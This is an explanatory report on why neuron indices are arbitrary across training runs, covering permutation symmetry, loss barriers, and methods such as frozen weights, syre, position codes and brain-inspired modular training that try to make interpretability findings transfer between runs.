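# Fixing Neuron Identity and the Transfer of Mechanistic Findings Across Training Runs

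## Why neurons cannot be compared by number across training runs

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A typical finding concerns specific parts, such as neurons, of one network from a single training run. If researchers train the same design again on the same data from a different random start, they usually get a network that performs about as well as the first. But its parts are in a different order, so researchers can't use a part's number in the first network to find its counterpart in the second. Could researchers train networks so that each neuron has the same role in every run, and would findings then carry over from one network to the next?

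The question matters because most work of this kind studies one model, and often one saved copy of it, as *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out. When someone finds a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a widely studied language model from 2019, we typically do not know whether the next larger model has it, or whether the same model would have it if trained from another random start. Part of the reason is a shortage of models with repeated training runs. The Pythia suite, a family of language models released with their training history for this sort of study, originally had one run per model size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five small sizes, and warned that conclusions from single runs "may be misleading or incomplete".

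### The parts and their names

A simple neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function called a nonlinearity to the sum. The result is its activation. A common nonlinearity is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden. The number in "neuron 17" of a hidden layer refers only to the neuron's row in a table of weights.

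A training run is one complete training of a network. It starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests proposed circuits by changing the values passing through the rest of the network. For example, a language model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". The researchers then overwrite the values passing through the connections outside the circuit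 with values from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The researchers look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. This overwriting is related to ablation, which means switching off a part, or replacing its output with an average, to see what depends on it.

### Two networks that differ only in their numbering

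Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output, and suppose its task is to return x unchanged. Network A does this by computing

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

In network A, neuron 1 computes relu(x), neuron 2 computes relu(−x), and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. For x = 3, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they are 0 and 3, and the output is −3. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, and their output weights are swapped too, so it gives the same output as network A on every input.

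Suppose a researcher studies A and switches off neuron 1. The output drops to zero for every positive input and stays the same for negative inputs, so the researcher reports that neuron 1 carries the positive half of the range. A colleague tries to replicate this on B, switches off neuron 1, and loses the negative half instead. Both results are correct, because the finding was about relu(x), which is computed by a neuron with a different number in B.

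The same thing happens in any layer of this type. Write the network as f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights (one row per hidden neuron), W₂ holds the outgoing weights (one column per hidden neuron) and σ is the nonlinearity. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its entries. Permutation symmetry is the fact that the replacement

(W₂, W₁) → (W₂ Pᵀ, P W₁)

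leaves the function unchanged. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the proof in one line:

W₂ Pᵀ σ(P W₁ x) = W₂ Pᵀ P σ(W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x).

The first step depends on the nonlinearity being elementwise. It applies the same function to each neuron's sum separately, so reordering before it or after it comes to the same thing. The second step holds because Pᵀ undoes P. In network A, both W₁ and W₂ have the entries (1, −1). Swapping the neurons turns both into (−1, 1), and that is network B. (Relu allows a further symmetry, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also changes nothing.)

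A layer of m neurons has m! orderings, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m, so the toy network has two. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a count of about 10^3498 for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. By comparison, an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. The symmetry also holds in the convolutional networks that process images, where whole channels can be swapped, and in transformers, the design behind current language models.

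### What happens on the line between two networks

Averaging the weights of two networks makes the mismatch measurable. In the toy case, both networks perform perfectly, but their incoming weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to (0, 0), as do their outgoing weights, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

The loss barrier measures this. It is the loss at the midpoint between two sets of weights minus the average loss of the two endpoints:

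L(½θ_A + ½θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where θ stands for all the weights of a network. Suppose the inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the loss is the average squared error. A and B have a loss of 0, the midpoint has a loss of 1/3, and so the barrier is 1/3. A quarter of the way from A to B, the network outputs x/4 and the loss is already 3/16. If we first swap B's neurons back, B becomes A and the barrier vanishes. Some researchers, Ainsworth and colleagues among them, take the highest point on the line instead of the midpoint. In this example the two definitions agree.

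Two trained networks are linearly mode connected when all the networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Independently trained networks usually are not. Lim and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers separately on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and measured an average barrier, or rise in loss, of about 3.3 at the midpoint between them. The midpoint networks therefore did worse on average than assigning equal probability to every class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3.

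The toy networks differ only in the order of their neurons, but two real runs may also have learned different things, so a barrier between them may not come from neuron order alone. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of differently seeded Pythia models on multiple-choice science questions, agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models had similar overall accuracy but disagreed on many individual questions. Reordering neurons cannot remove these disagreements, because it does not change a model's answers.

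### Why the numbering is an accident of the start

Nothing in the training data favours A over B. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) give a short proof of the general point in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*.

1. The usual recipe draws the starting weights of a layer independently from one distribution. A given start and the same start with its neurons reordered are therefore equally probable.
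2. If you reorder the neurons, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) reorders in the same way. One training step on the reordered network thus gives the reordered version of what the step would have given on the original.
3. The same is true of the next step, and by induction of every later one, provided both networks see the same data in the same order. A reordered start leads to a reordered finish.

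So for every random start that ends in A, there is an equally likely start, with the two rows swapped, that ends in B, and over many seeds the two orderings turn up equally often. Laurent and colleagues also trained a real version of the toy example, with 10,000 networks of two hidden neurons each learning the easy task of separating two clusters of points. When they plotted all the networks' output weights, the most common solution appeared twice, once for each order of the neurons.

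The idea is older than this proof. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) already describes a neuron's index as an arbitrary label, both before and after training. The most recent statement, in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026), gives two conditions. The starting distribution must treat all neurons of a layer alike, and so must the training procedure, including the stopping rule. The usual initialisation schemes meet the first condition. The two standard training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, meet the second as long as the loss and the stopping rule also treat the neurons alike. Laurent and colleagues suspect that some newer, learned optimisers do not meet the second condition.

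Suppose two training runs have learned exactly the same roles, one per neuron, but in a random order relative to each other. A random ordering leaves on average one item in its original place, whatever the length of the list. In a layer of 512 neurons, we should therefore expect only one neuron to have the same role at the same number in both runs by chance, and we could not tell from the numbers which one it is.

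Starting every run from the same weights makes neurons comparable by number if nothing else changes, because the run then repeats itself. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested what happens when the order of the training data changes. They trained two copies of one untrained image classifier on the same data in different random orders, then measured error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Error stayed roughly flat only for the smallest network they tried. For the others, it rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when they trained a single network for a while before splitting it into two copies. The shared training needed was 3% of the total for one mid-sized network (ResNet-20) and 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). These results are only indirect evidence about neurons'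 roles. Flat error is consistent with each numbered neuron having the same role in both copies, but Frankle and colleagues did not check what any neuron did.

### Checkpoints are a different problem

Within one run, a number refers to the same neuron throughout training. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so neuron 17 at one checkpoint is the continuation of neuron 17 at the checkpoint before. We can therefore follow a neuron over time and check whether its function has changed, as it often has.

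Tigges and colleagues followed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. After about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model learned to copy the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. At 30 billion tokens, it abruptly stopped doing so. As heads like this one lost their function, others took it over, and the overall procedure for the task stayed the same.

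The neurons that respond to a given feature of the input also change during a training run. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked which neurons respond most to each of 169 elements of the Python programming language while a model trained on two trillion tokens. The model's error levelled off within the first 4% of training for the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it directly, but the set of responding neurons was still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169. When Wilam removed the neurons that had responded most to an element at the 4% mark from the finished model, the damage was not reliably greater than from removing the same number of neurons at random.

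A neuron's role can change during a training run, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants findings to last. Researchers can measure this change because the neuron keeps the same index throughout the run. The index doesn't link neurons across seeds, so comparing neuron 17 in one run with neuron 17 in another amounts to comparing two neurons picked at random from the same layer. A method for fixing the numbering across seeds might still leave roles changing within each run.

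### Three grades of transfer

"The finding transfers" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

- **Transfer by index.** The finding holds at the same number in the second network. "Switching off neuron 1 destroys the positive half" is true of A and false of B, so it fails here.
- **Transfer after matching.** The finding holds once someone has worked out which neuron of one network corresponds to which neuron of the other. Neuron 1 of A corresponds to neuron 2 of B, and switching off neuron 2 in B does destroy the positive half.
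- **Transfer of description.** Only the account of the algorithm holds: "the network separates the positive part of the input from the negative part and subtracts one from the other."

A description can transfer between networks even when their neurons can't be matched one to one. Suppose a network C has three hidden neurons, two of which compute relu(x) and contribute half of it each, while the third computes relu(−x). The description fits C, but no one-to-one matching with A exists, and switching off either of the first two neurons only halves the output for positive inputs. The description can also fail to transfer. A network D that computes relu(x + 1) − 1 also returns x for every input between −1 and 1, but it never separates positive from negative inputs. Two real networks may be related as A is to B, to C or to D, and which relation holds has to be tested empirically. According to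 the survey of earlier work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), small networks trained on a type of algebra problem learned the same general algorithm from seed to seed but with different particular representations, so only the description transferred.

Researchers have taken four approaches to this problem. The first is to break the symmetry in the weights, so that neuron 17 differs from neuron 18 before training begins, making it more likely to end up in the same role each time. Lim and colleagues do this by freezing some weights at random values that all runs share, though they did not explore the effect on interpretability in depth. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that a network with no exact symmetry can still have neurons that are interchangeable on the data it actually receives. The second approach gives neurons positions in space and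 trains the network so that a neuron's location is related to its function, as in parts of the brain. The third, used by Ainsworth and colleagues, leaves training unchanged and matches the neurons afterwards. The fourth is to look for features, subspaces or whole algorithms that recur across runs, instead of comparing neurons. Biderman and colleagues lean this way. They regard a claim like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" as an implementation detail, and think a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same from run to run.

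## The case for breaking the symmetry in the weights or the starting point

The proof that neuron numbers are arbitrary holds only if the starting weights and the training procedure treat all neurons in a layer alike. A researcher can change either one. If neuron 17 differs from neuron 18 in the same way in every run, the proof no longer applies, and some orderings become more likely than others. If the difference is strong enough, every run might produce the same ordering. Researchers would then not need to match neurons after training, so comparing a hundred networks would be as easy as comparing two.

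### Giving every run the same start

The simplest way to tell neurons apart is to start every run from the same random weights. In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, this was enough to make copies agree only for the smallest network. Copies of the other networks also had to share some of their training before splitting. Copies that split later agreed better, and this doesn't seem to be because they had less time to drift apart. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split, however late it came, the results were the same.

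The copies in those experiments saw the data in different orders, which pushed them apart at every step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, nudged the weights of one, and then trained both on the same data in the same order with no other randomness. Nudging a single weight near the beginning of training reliably left a loss barrier between the two finished networks, but the same nudge later did not. Wider or shallower networks were less sensitive, as were those with a longer warm-up (a gradual increase in step size at the start), but no combination of these removed the sensitivity near the start.

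A shared starting point puts the neurons in the same order, but nothing keeps them in that order during training. A loss barrier between two runs doesn't by itself prove that any neurons moved. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, so two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model have a fair chance of keeping their neurons in the same order. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining.

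### Freezing some of the weights

A more durable method is to build the difference between neurons into the network, so that it lasts through training. In the toy network that returns x, suppose we freeze neuron 1's incoming weight at 1 in every run. Neuron 1 then always computes relu(x). To get negative inputs right, the network also needs a neuron with a negative incoming weight, and only neuron 2 can have one. Every network that solves the task therefore has its neurons in the same order as network A, and training can't produce network B.

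Lim and colleagues do the same thing on a larger scale in what they call W-asymmetric networks. The recipe has four steps.

1. For each neuron, pick some of its incoming weights at random. Record the choice in a table M, with 0 for the weights to freeze and 1 for the rest. Each neuron's row in M must have its own pattern.
2. Draw random values for the frozen weights from a bell curve with standard deviation κ, and store them in a table F.
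3. Build the layer from the weights W′ = M⊙W + (1−M)⊙F, where ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Training can change only W.
4. Use the same M and F in every run. Only the starting values of W and the order of the data differ between seeds.

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, its row of M is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the second entry of its row of F is 0.8. Its weights are then (w₁, 0.8, w₃, w₄), and the second weight stays at 0.8 in every run. In convolutional networks, Lim and colleagues freeze either whole filters or some entries in each filter.

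The frozen weights have to be large. Lim and colleagues say the difference in size between frozen and trainable weights is important for breaking the symmetry, and give the example of κ = 1 when the trainable weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03. In their small digit classifier, each second-layer neuron has 512 inputs, and 64 of its weights are frozen with κ = 1. If the inputs are independent and of similar size, those 64 weights account for about 99% of the variance in the neuron's sum when training begins. Each neuron therefore starts out as mostly a fixed random function of its inputs, the same in every run, which makes it plausible that neuron 17 would drift towards similar roles each time. It also makes a W-asymmetric network rather different from an ordinary one. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this, and list the large frozen weights as a possible cause of their results apart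 from the broken symmetry.

Their theorem is about the wiring diagram, the network drawn as a graph of neurons and connections. If the rows of each M are all different and none is all zeros, the hidden neurons cannot be relabelled without changing the diagram. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The inputs have fixed positions, so a relabelling of the first hidden layer that preserves the diagram must leave its table M unchanged. No two rows of M are equal, so moving any neuron would change M. The inputs to the second hidden layer are therefore fixed too, and the argument repeats up to the output.

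The theorem covers only networks whose frozen weights are all zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections. Lim and colleagues leave the case they actually use, with large frozen weights, to future work. They also prove that a wide enough four-layer W-asymmetric network can use spare neurons to cancel out its frozen weights and reproduce any ordinary two-layer network exactly. They note that it can therefore reproduce every reordering of that two-layer network, so it has at least as many symmetries. These symmetries don't contradict the theorem, because they aren't relabellings of the diagram, but many different weight settings can still compute the same function.

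### Changing the nonlinearity instead

Permutation symmetry also depends on the nonlinearity treating each neuron separately. The second design by Lim and colleagues, the σ-asymmetric network, removes that condition. It replaces relu with a function they call FiGLU,

σ(x) = η(Fx) ⊙ x,

where x is the list of the layer's sums, F is a fixed random table and η is the sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron's sum gets multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, and the gate depends on a fixed random mixture of all the sums in the layer. If two neurons swap places, their gates do not swap with them, so the output changes. Lim and colleagues prove that FiGLU has no permutation symmetry, with probability 1 over the choice of F. A guarantee that no symmetry of any kind remains is harder to get. Theirs covers only two-layer networks with square, invertible weight tables,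 and assumes a nonlinearity with no linear symmetry at all, which is more than they prove about FiGLU.

They also tried the simpler idea of fixing each neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. This should put the neurons in order, but it did not lower the barrier between networks. The average barrier between two image classifiers was 3.8 to 10.6, depending on the range of the biases, compared with about 3.3 for ordinary networks. A difference that distinguishes neurons in theory may therefore not help in training.

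### How far the barriers fall

Lim and colleagues then measured the loss barrier at the midpoint between independently trained networks. They matched neurons only for the Git Re-Basin comparison, which uses Ainsworth and colleagues' method of reordering one network's neurons to fit the other's.

| Network | Standard | Standard, after Git Re-Basin | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
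| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| The same, eight times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network on a citation dataset | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The W-asymmetric networks have the lowest barrier in every row. In the wide ResNet, the barrier almost disappears without any neuron matching, which is the best evidence for the whole approach. The σ-asymmetric networks have lower barriers than standard networks, but higher barriers than standard networks after matching. Several variants that Lim and colleagues tried did not help.

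The result is weaker for the ResNet of ordinary width. Its barrier of 0.934 is still large and varied a lot between pairs of networks, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Freezing weights removed about 72% of the standard barrier, compared with 99% in the wide version. The remaining barrier could come from neurons that still ended up in different places or from runs that learned different things, and we can't tell which from the barrier alone. Width also helps networks trained without frozen weights after matching, so both width and the frozen weights contribute to the near-perfect figure for the wide ResNet.

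Lim and colleagues offer a few possible reasons why frozen weights beat matching. Git Re-Basin may fail to find the best reordering, symmetries other than reordering may matter, or W-asymmetric networks may have some other property that makes them easy to average. In the last case, the low barrier would be weaker evidence about neuron order than it seems.

### What it costs

W-asymmetric networks take longer to train. Standard ResNets needed 11 epochs (passes through the data) on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while W-asymmetric ones needed up to 72 with the most extreme settings for the number and size of frozen weights.

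Accuracy can also fall, although Lim and colleagues present the relevant figures as a sign of less overfitting. In a collection of 10,000 small ResNets of each type, the standard ones averaged 73.8% on test images and the W-asymmetric ones 64.0%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from one point to nothing, but that is a small gain for a loss of almost ten points in test accuracy. The graph networks lost much less on held-out data, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 70.1%, while their training accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.7%. Among Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight, the W-asymmetric versions mostly did better by a point or two. So the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but anyone who wants to train a large model this way would have to show that it can be avoided at that scale.

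Two runs can have a low barrier between them without having nearly equal weights. The W-asymmetric graph networks were almost as far apart as the standard ones, and the small W-asymmetric ResNets were farther apart than the standard ResNets (0.0051 per weight, against 0.0034). This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read the same circuit off the same weights in two runs, because what the runs have in common isn't the values of individual weights.

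### A gentler push: syre

Freezing weights rules out the swapped network. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, leave it possible and make it slightly more expensive. Their method, syre, builds on weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero. It trains on the loss

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ₀ is a fixed list of small random numbers, one per weight, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If we write φ for the weights the network actually uses, θ + θ₀, the same loss becomes ℓ(φ) + γ‖φ − θ₀‖². Weight decay now pulls every weight towards its own random target instead of zero.

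In the toy networks, A has the weights (1, −1) in both layers, and B has (−1, 1). If the targets are (0.1, −0.1) for the incoming weights and zero for the outgoing ones, the squared distance from the targets is 3.62 for A and 4.42 for B, so A's penalty is lower by 0.8γ. The difference is 0.008 at γ = 0.01, a setting that Ziyin and colleagues use in several experiments.

A gain of 0.008 is tiny next to the barrier of 1/3 between A and B, too small to push a run that starts close to B over it. The default that Ziyin and colleagues recommend is even smaller, with targets about a hundredth the size of ordinary starting weights.

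This makes sense because Ziyin and colleagues want to prevent what they call collapse, not to fix neuron identity. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, and the network behaves like a smaller one from then on. Even a very weak push is then enough to separate them. When Ziyin and colleagues started a network with some of its neurons identical, ordinary training stayed stuck while training with syre escaped. They also prove more than Lim and colleagues do. Under mild assumptions, the new loss has, with probability 1, no reflection symmetries, a class that includes swapping any two neurons. The method can be applied without knowing which symmetries the network had. But the proof doesn't establish whether the remaining asymmetry is strong enough to steer training.

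In one encouraging result, Ziyin and colleagues repeated the averaging test of Lim and colleagues and found that networks trained with syre did about as well as W-asymmetric ones. The test was easy, because it used small networks that classify handwritten digits, where the barrier between standard networks was only 0.188 to begin with. Bürgin and colleagues have since put both methods into a single formula and worked out when such schemes give neurons stable roles on real data.

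### Position codes from federated learning

People who work on federated learning have a practical reason to care about neuron order. In this setting many devices train copies of one model on their own private data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies weight by weight. If neurons change places on some devices, the average mixes up unrelated neurons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, tried to prevent this by tying each neuron to its number. In the stronger of their two versions, neuron j in a layer of J neurons has its sum multiplied by a fixed code,

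e_j = 1 + A sin(2πTj/J),

where A sets the strength and T the number of waves across the layer. They mostly used A = 0.1 and T = 1. In a layer of 512, neuron 128 then gets a code of 1.1 and neuron 384 a code of 0.9.

Strictly speaking, the codes don't switch off the permutation symmetry. Li and colleagues conclude that they do because accuracy fell when they shuffled a trained network's weights and left the codes in place, which doesn't happen in an ordinary network. But neurons 17 and 239 in this layer have exactly the same code, because the sine wave takes every value twice, so they can still swap freely. Any other pair can swap if training rescales their weights, by a factor of at most 1.22, to make up for their different codes. The codes therefore act mainly by changing the size of each neuron's updates, which is a weak influence compared with large frozen weights.

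Still, Li and colleagues examined individual neurons, which most of the papers on loss barriers don't do. They ran 500 test images through the server's model and a device's model and paired the neurons with the most similar activations. With the codes on, more neurons were paired with the neuron at the same index. They also identified the class of image each neuron contributed to most, and with the codes on, this class matched at more indices across the two models. This is direct evidence on transfer by index, though only for a coarse description of what a neuron does. The setting is also favourable to transfer, because the server sends every device the same weights at the start of each round. The two models had therefore recently shared the same weights and were not independent runs.

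Neurons may not have been moving much even without the codes. Li and colleagues estimated that displacing about 3.8% of the neurons on each device would reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 as much as very unequal data did. The codes improved accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points in federated learning but reduced it slightly in ordinary training.

### Building the order into the starting weights

Al Ammiri's *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry* gives training runs a partly shared starting point. The method, Theory-Init, sets the first layer's weights by a fixed rule, so each neuron there starts with the same weights in every run. Each middle layer starts as I + Δ, where I is the identity matrix, which passes each value to the neuron with the same number in the next layer, and Δ is small random noise. The output layer starts with small random weights. Neuron 17 in each middle layer therefore starts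 as a rough copy of neuron 17 in the layer before, which carries the first layer's order through the whole network. At the start, runs with different seeds differ only in the noise and the output layer.

The tests covered four regression tasks and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Two Theory-Init networks from different seeds finished close together, while pairs with a standard random start finished about ten times farther apart. When Git Re-Basin was used to match two Theory-Init networks, it returned the identity permutation, which leaves every neuron in place. For two standard networks, it reordered the neurons. The effect on neuron order does not depend on which fixed rule sets the first layer. If the rule also encodes some theory of the task, accuracy improves on physics-heavy problems.

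An identity permutation is closer to what we want than a low barrier because it specifies which neuron corresponds to which. However, if two networks start almost equal and their weights don't move far, a method that compares weights will match each neuron to its own number whatever the neurons have learned. The small distance between the finished networks fits that explanation. The result also may not hold in larger networks, where Kwok and colleagues found that a much smaller difference at the start was enough to separate two runs. Theory-Init has no frozen weights or lasting penalty to pull the neurons back if they drift apart.

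### From weights to neurons

Most of the evidence so far consists of loss barriers, which are measured on weights, and even a barrier of exactly zero doesn't guarantee that a finding about neuron 1 carries over to another run. For example, a version of the toy network could have three hidden neurons, where neurons 1 and 2 both compute relu(x) and neuron 3 computes relu(−x). In one run the outgoing weights are (1, 0, −1), and in another they are (0, 1, −1). Both networks return x, and so does every network on the line between them, because the first two outgoing weights always add up to 1. The loss barrier between the runs is therefore zero. But switching off neuron 1 makes the output zero for every positive input in the first run and changes nothing in the second.

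Real networks have plenty of spare neurons, so this case is plausible. Freezing the incoming weights would not prevent it either, because the two runs differ only in which of two similar neurons the next layer uses.

Another experiment by Lim and colleagues bears on whether positions carry meaning across runs. They trained a second network to predict each small ResNet's test accuracy from its weights alone. The simplest version took the weights as one long list, so it could succeed only if a given place in the list meant something similar from one ResNet to the next. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.39 for standard ResNets and 0.86 for W-asymmetric ones. This large improvement was measured across thousands of networks at once, which can't easily be done with pairwise matching. But versions that ignore neuron order also improved, one of them from 0.62 to 0.86, so a good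 part of the gain must come from something other than consistent positions. It is also possible to predict a network's accuracy without identifying what any of its neurons do.

Lim and colleagues left interpretability largely unexplored. The obvious experiment would be to train several W-asymmetric networks with the same M and F from different seeds, switch off neuron 17 in each, and see whether the same behaviour breaks. If it did, that would be evidence for transfer by index, which low barriers alone cannot provide.

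## The case for giving neurons positions in space

Frozen weights and position codes tell neurons apart by numbers that have no meaning of their own. A researcher could instead give every neuron a position in space and make training depend on it, so that a neuron's location might reveal something about its function. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, take this idea from the brain. Brains are highly modular, with separate parts doing separate jobs, and ordinary neural networks are much less so. Liu and colleagues conjecture that permutation symmetry is the reason. The usual penalties on weights share this symmetry, so nothing in training favours putting related neurons together. In a brain, longer connections use more energy, take up more room and delay signals more. If training penalised long connections in an artificial network, it should produce modules visible in a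 drawing of the network.

They aimed to make a single network readable, not to compare runs. But if each function also settled in the same place in every run, researchers could compare runs by location.

### A price on long connections

Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), has three parts.

1. Each neuron gets fixed coordinates. The neurons of a layer are spread evenly along a line of length A, and the layers are stacked a fixed distance apart.
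2. The loss gains a penalty λ Σ d|w|, where w is the weight of a connection, d its length and λ the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all connections, and biases carry a similar charge. If A is 0, all connections have the same length, and this becomes the standard L1 penalty, which pushes all weights towards zero equally.
3. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer. It swaps each one with whichever neuron in the same layer shortens the wiring most, if any swap helps.

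Suppose a layer has two inputs, p on the left and q on the right, with hidden neuron 1 directly above p and neuron 2 directly above q. The columns are 1 apart and the layers 0.5 apart. Liu and colleagues add the horizontal and vertical distances, so a straight connection has length 0.5 and a crossing one 1.5. Neuron 1 reads only q, with weight 2, and neuron 2 reads only p, with weight −1. The penalty before and after swapping the two neurons is

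before: λ(1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1) = 4.5λ

after: λ(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5λ.

If the network has one output halfway between the columns, the outgoing wiring is the same length either way. The swap doesn't change the network's function, but the same move would be hard to make through ordinary training, which would have to remove one connection while building another and could raise the error along the way. Liu and colleagues found that training without swaps can get stuck with long connections.

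The swap step reorders neurons, as Git Re-Basin does, but it orders each network to reduce wiring cost instead of matching one network to another. If two runs learned the same neurons in different orders, and only one order had the lowest wiring cost, a thorough enough search would put both runs in that order. BIMT's search is less thorough because it tries one swap at a time, and only for the most heavily connected neurons.

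Within a single network, the results are easy to interpret. One network trained to compute two formulas, each using two of its four inputs, split into two unconnected halves. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. On another formula, the loss rose about tenfold, though from a very low level. All these networks were small, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at a larger scale. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for extracting the modules and working out what they do.

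### The orders a layout cannot tell apart

A wiring penalty does not distinguish between the toy networks A and B introduced at the start of this report. In each network, both hidden neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of size 1, and the penalty ignores signs. Swapping the neurons therefore leaves the penalty the same, wherever we put the input and output.

Larger networks have mirror images with the same penalty, because reflecting every layer of a symmetrical layout from left to right keeps all connections the same length. Fixing the inputs in place can prevent this, because a neuron connected to the leftmost input then has a shorter connection if it stays on the left. But by default, Liu and colleagues let inputs and outputs swap places too, so two unconnected halves, like those in the formula example, can also swap sides with little or no increase in the penalty.

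Neurons that sit close together are nearly interchangeable. Suppose 512 neurons share a line of length 2, the length Liu and colleagues use in most of their experiments. Neighbours are then about 0.004 apart, so swapping two neighbours changes the length of any connection by at most 0.004. If the weights of each neuron add up to 10 in absolute value, the swap changes the penalty by at most 0.08λ, compared with 3λ in the two-neuron example. A layout like this might determine which region of a layer a function ends up in, but is unlikely to determine the exact neuron.

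### BIMT networks from different seeds

Liu and colleagues tested how stable their modules were on modular addition, where a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The network in their main example looked like a tree with three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare this to majority voting, though a strict majority vote among three would still give the right answer without one voter.

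In the first test, they kept the seed fixed and added a little random noise to the starting weights. Even with noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁶, the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity to small changes early in training. The stable positions are mild evidence for transfer by index at the level of whole modules. However, these runs started from almost identical weights, so the positions may come from the shared start rather than the layout.

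The second test used different seeds, and the modules formed in diverse patterns. Across seeds, though, the number of modules was usually odd, and many groups of three neurons in the first hidden layer each connected to a single neuron in the second.

This is evidence that a description of one network can transfer to another. Someone who had studied one of these networks could predict that the next would probably have an odd number of modules and many three-to-one connections, but not which neurons would form them. The evidence is also informal, since Liu and colleagues compared drawings of the networks and didn't measure how much the positions overlapped.

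### Looking for circuits in a BIMT network

A network with fewer and shorter connections might at least make circuits easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this on five small networks that classify handwritten digits, one for each combination of BIMT's ingredients. To find a circuit that detects circles, Nainani ran a network on a digit without a closed loop, such as a 3, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a similar digit with a loop, such as an 8. The neurons whose replaced activations brought the output closest to the output for the 8 formed the circuit. Nainani also searched for a circuit that detects straight lines.

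The table shows the gap between the circuit's outputs and the full network's (lower is better) and the sparsity of the circle circuit (higher means fewer connections).

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines | Sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.864 |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.955 |
| L1 penalty and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 0.963 |
| L1 penalty weighted by distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.982 |
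| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.986 |

BIMT has the best figure in every column, but most of the improvement comes from the plain L1 penalty, which doesn't use positions. On straight lines, BIMT and plain L1 differ by far less than the margin of error (about 0.3 for each). The search for circuits was only about 2% faster with BIMT than with no penalty, and the swaps increased training memory by almost half.

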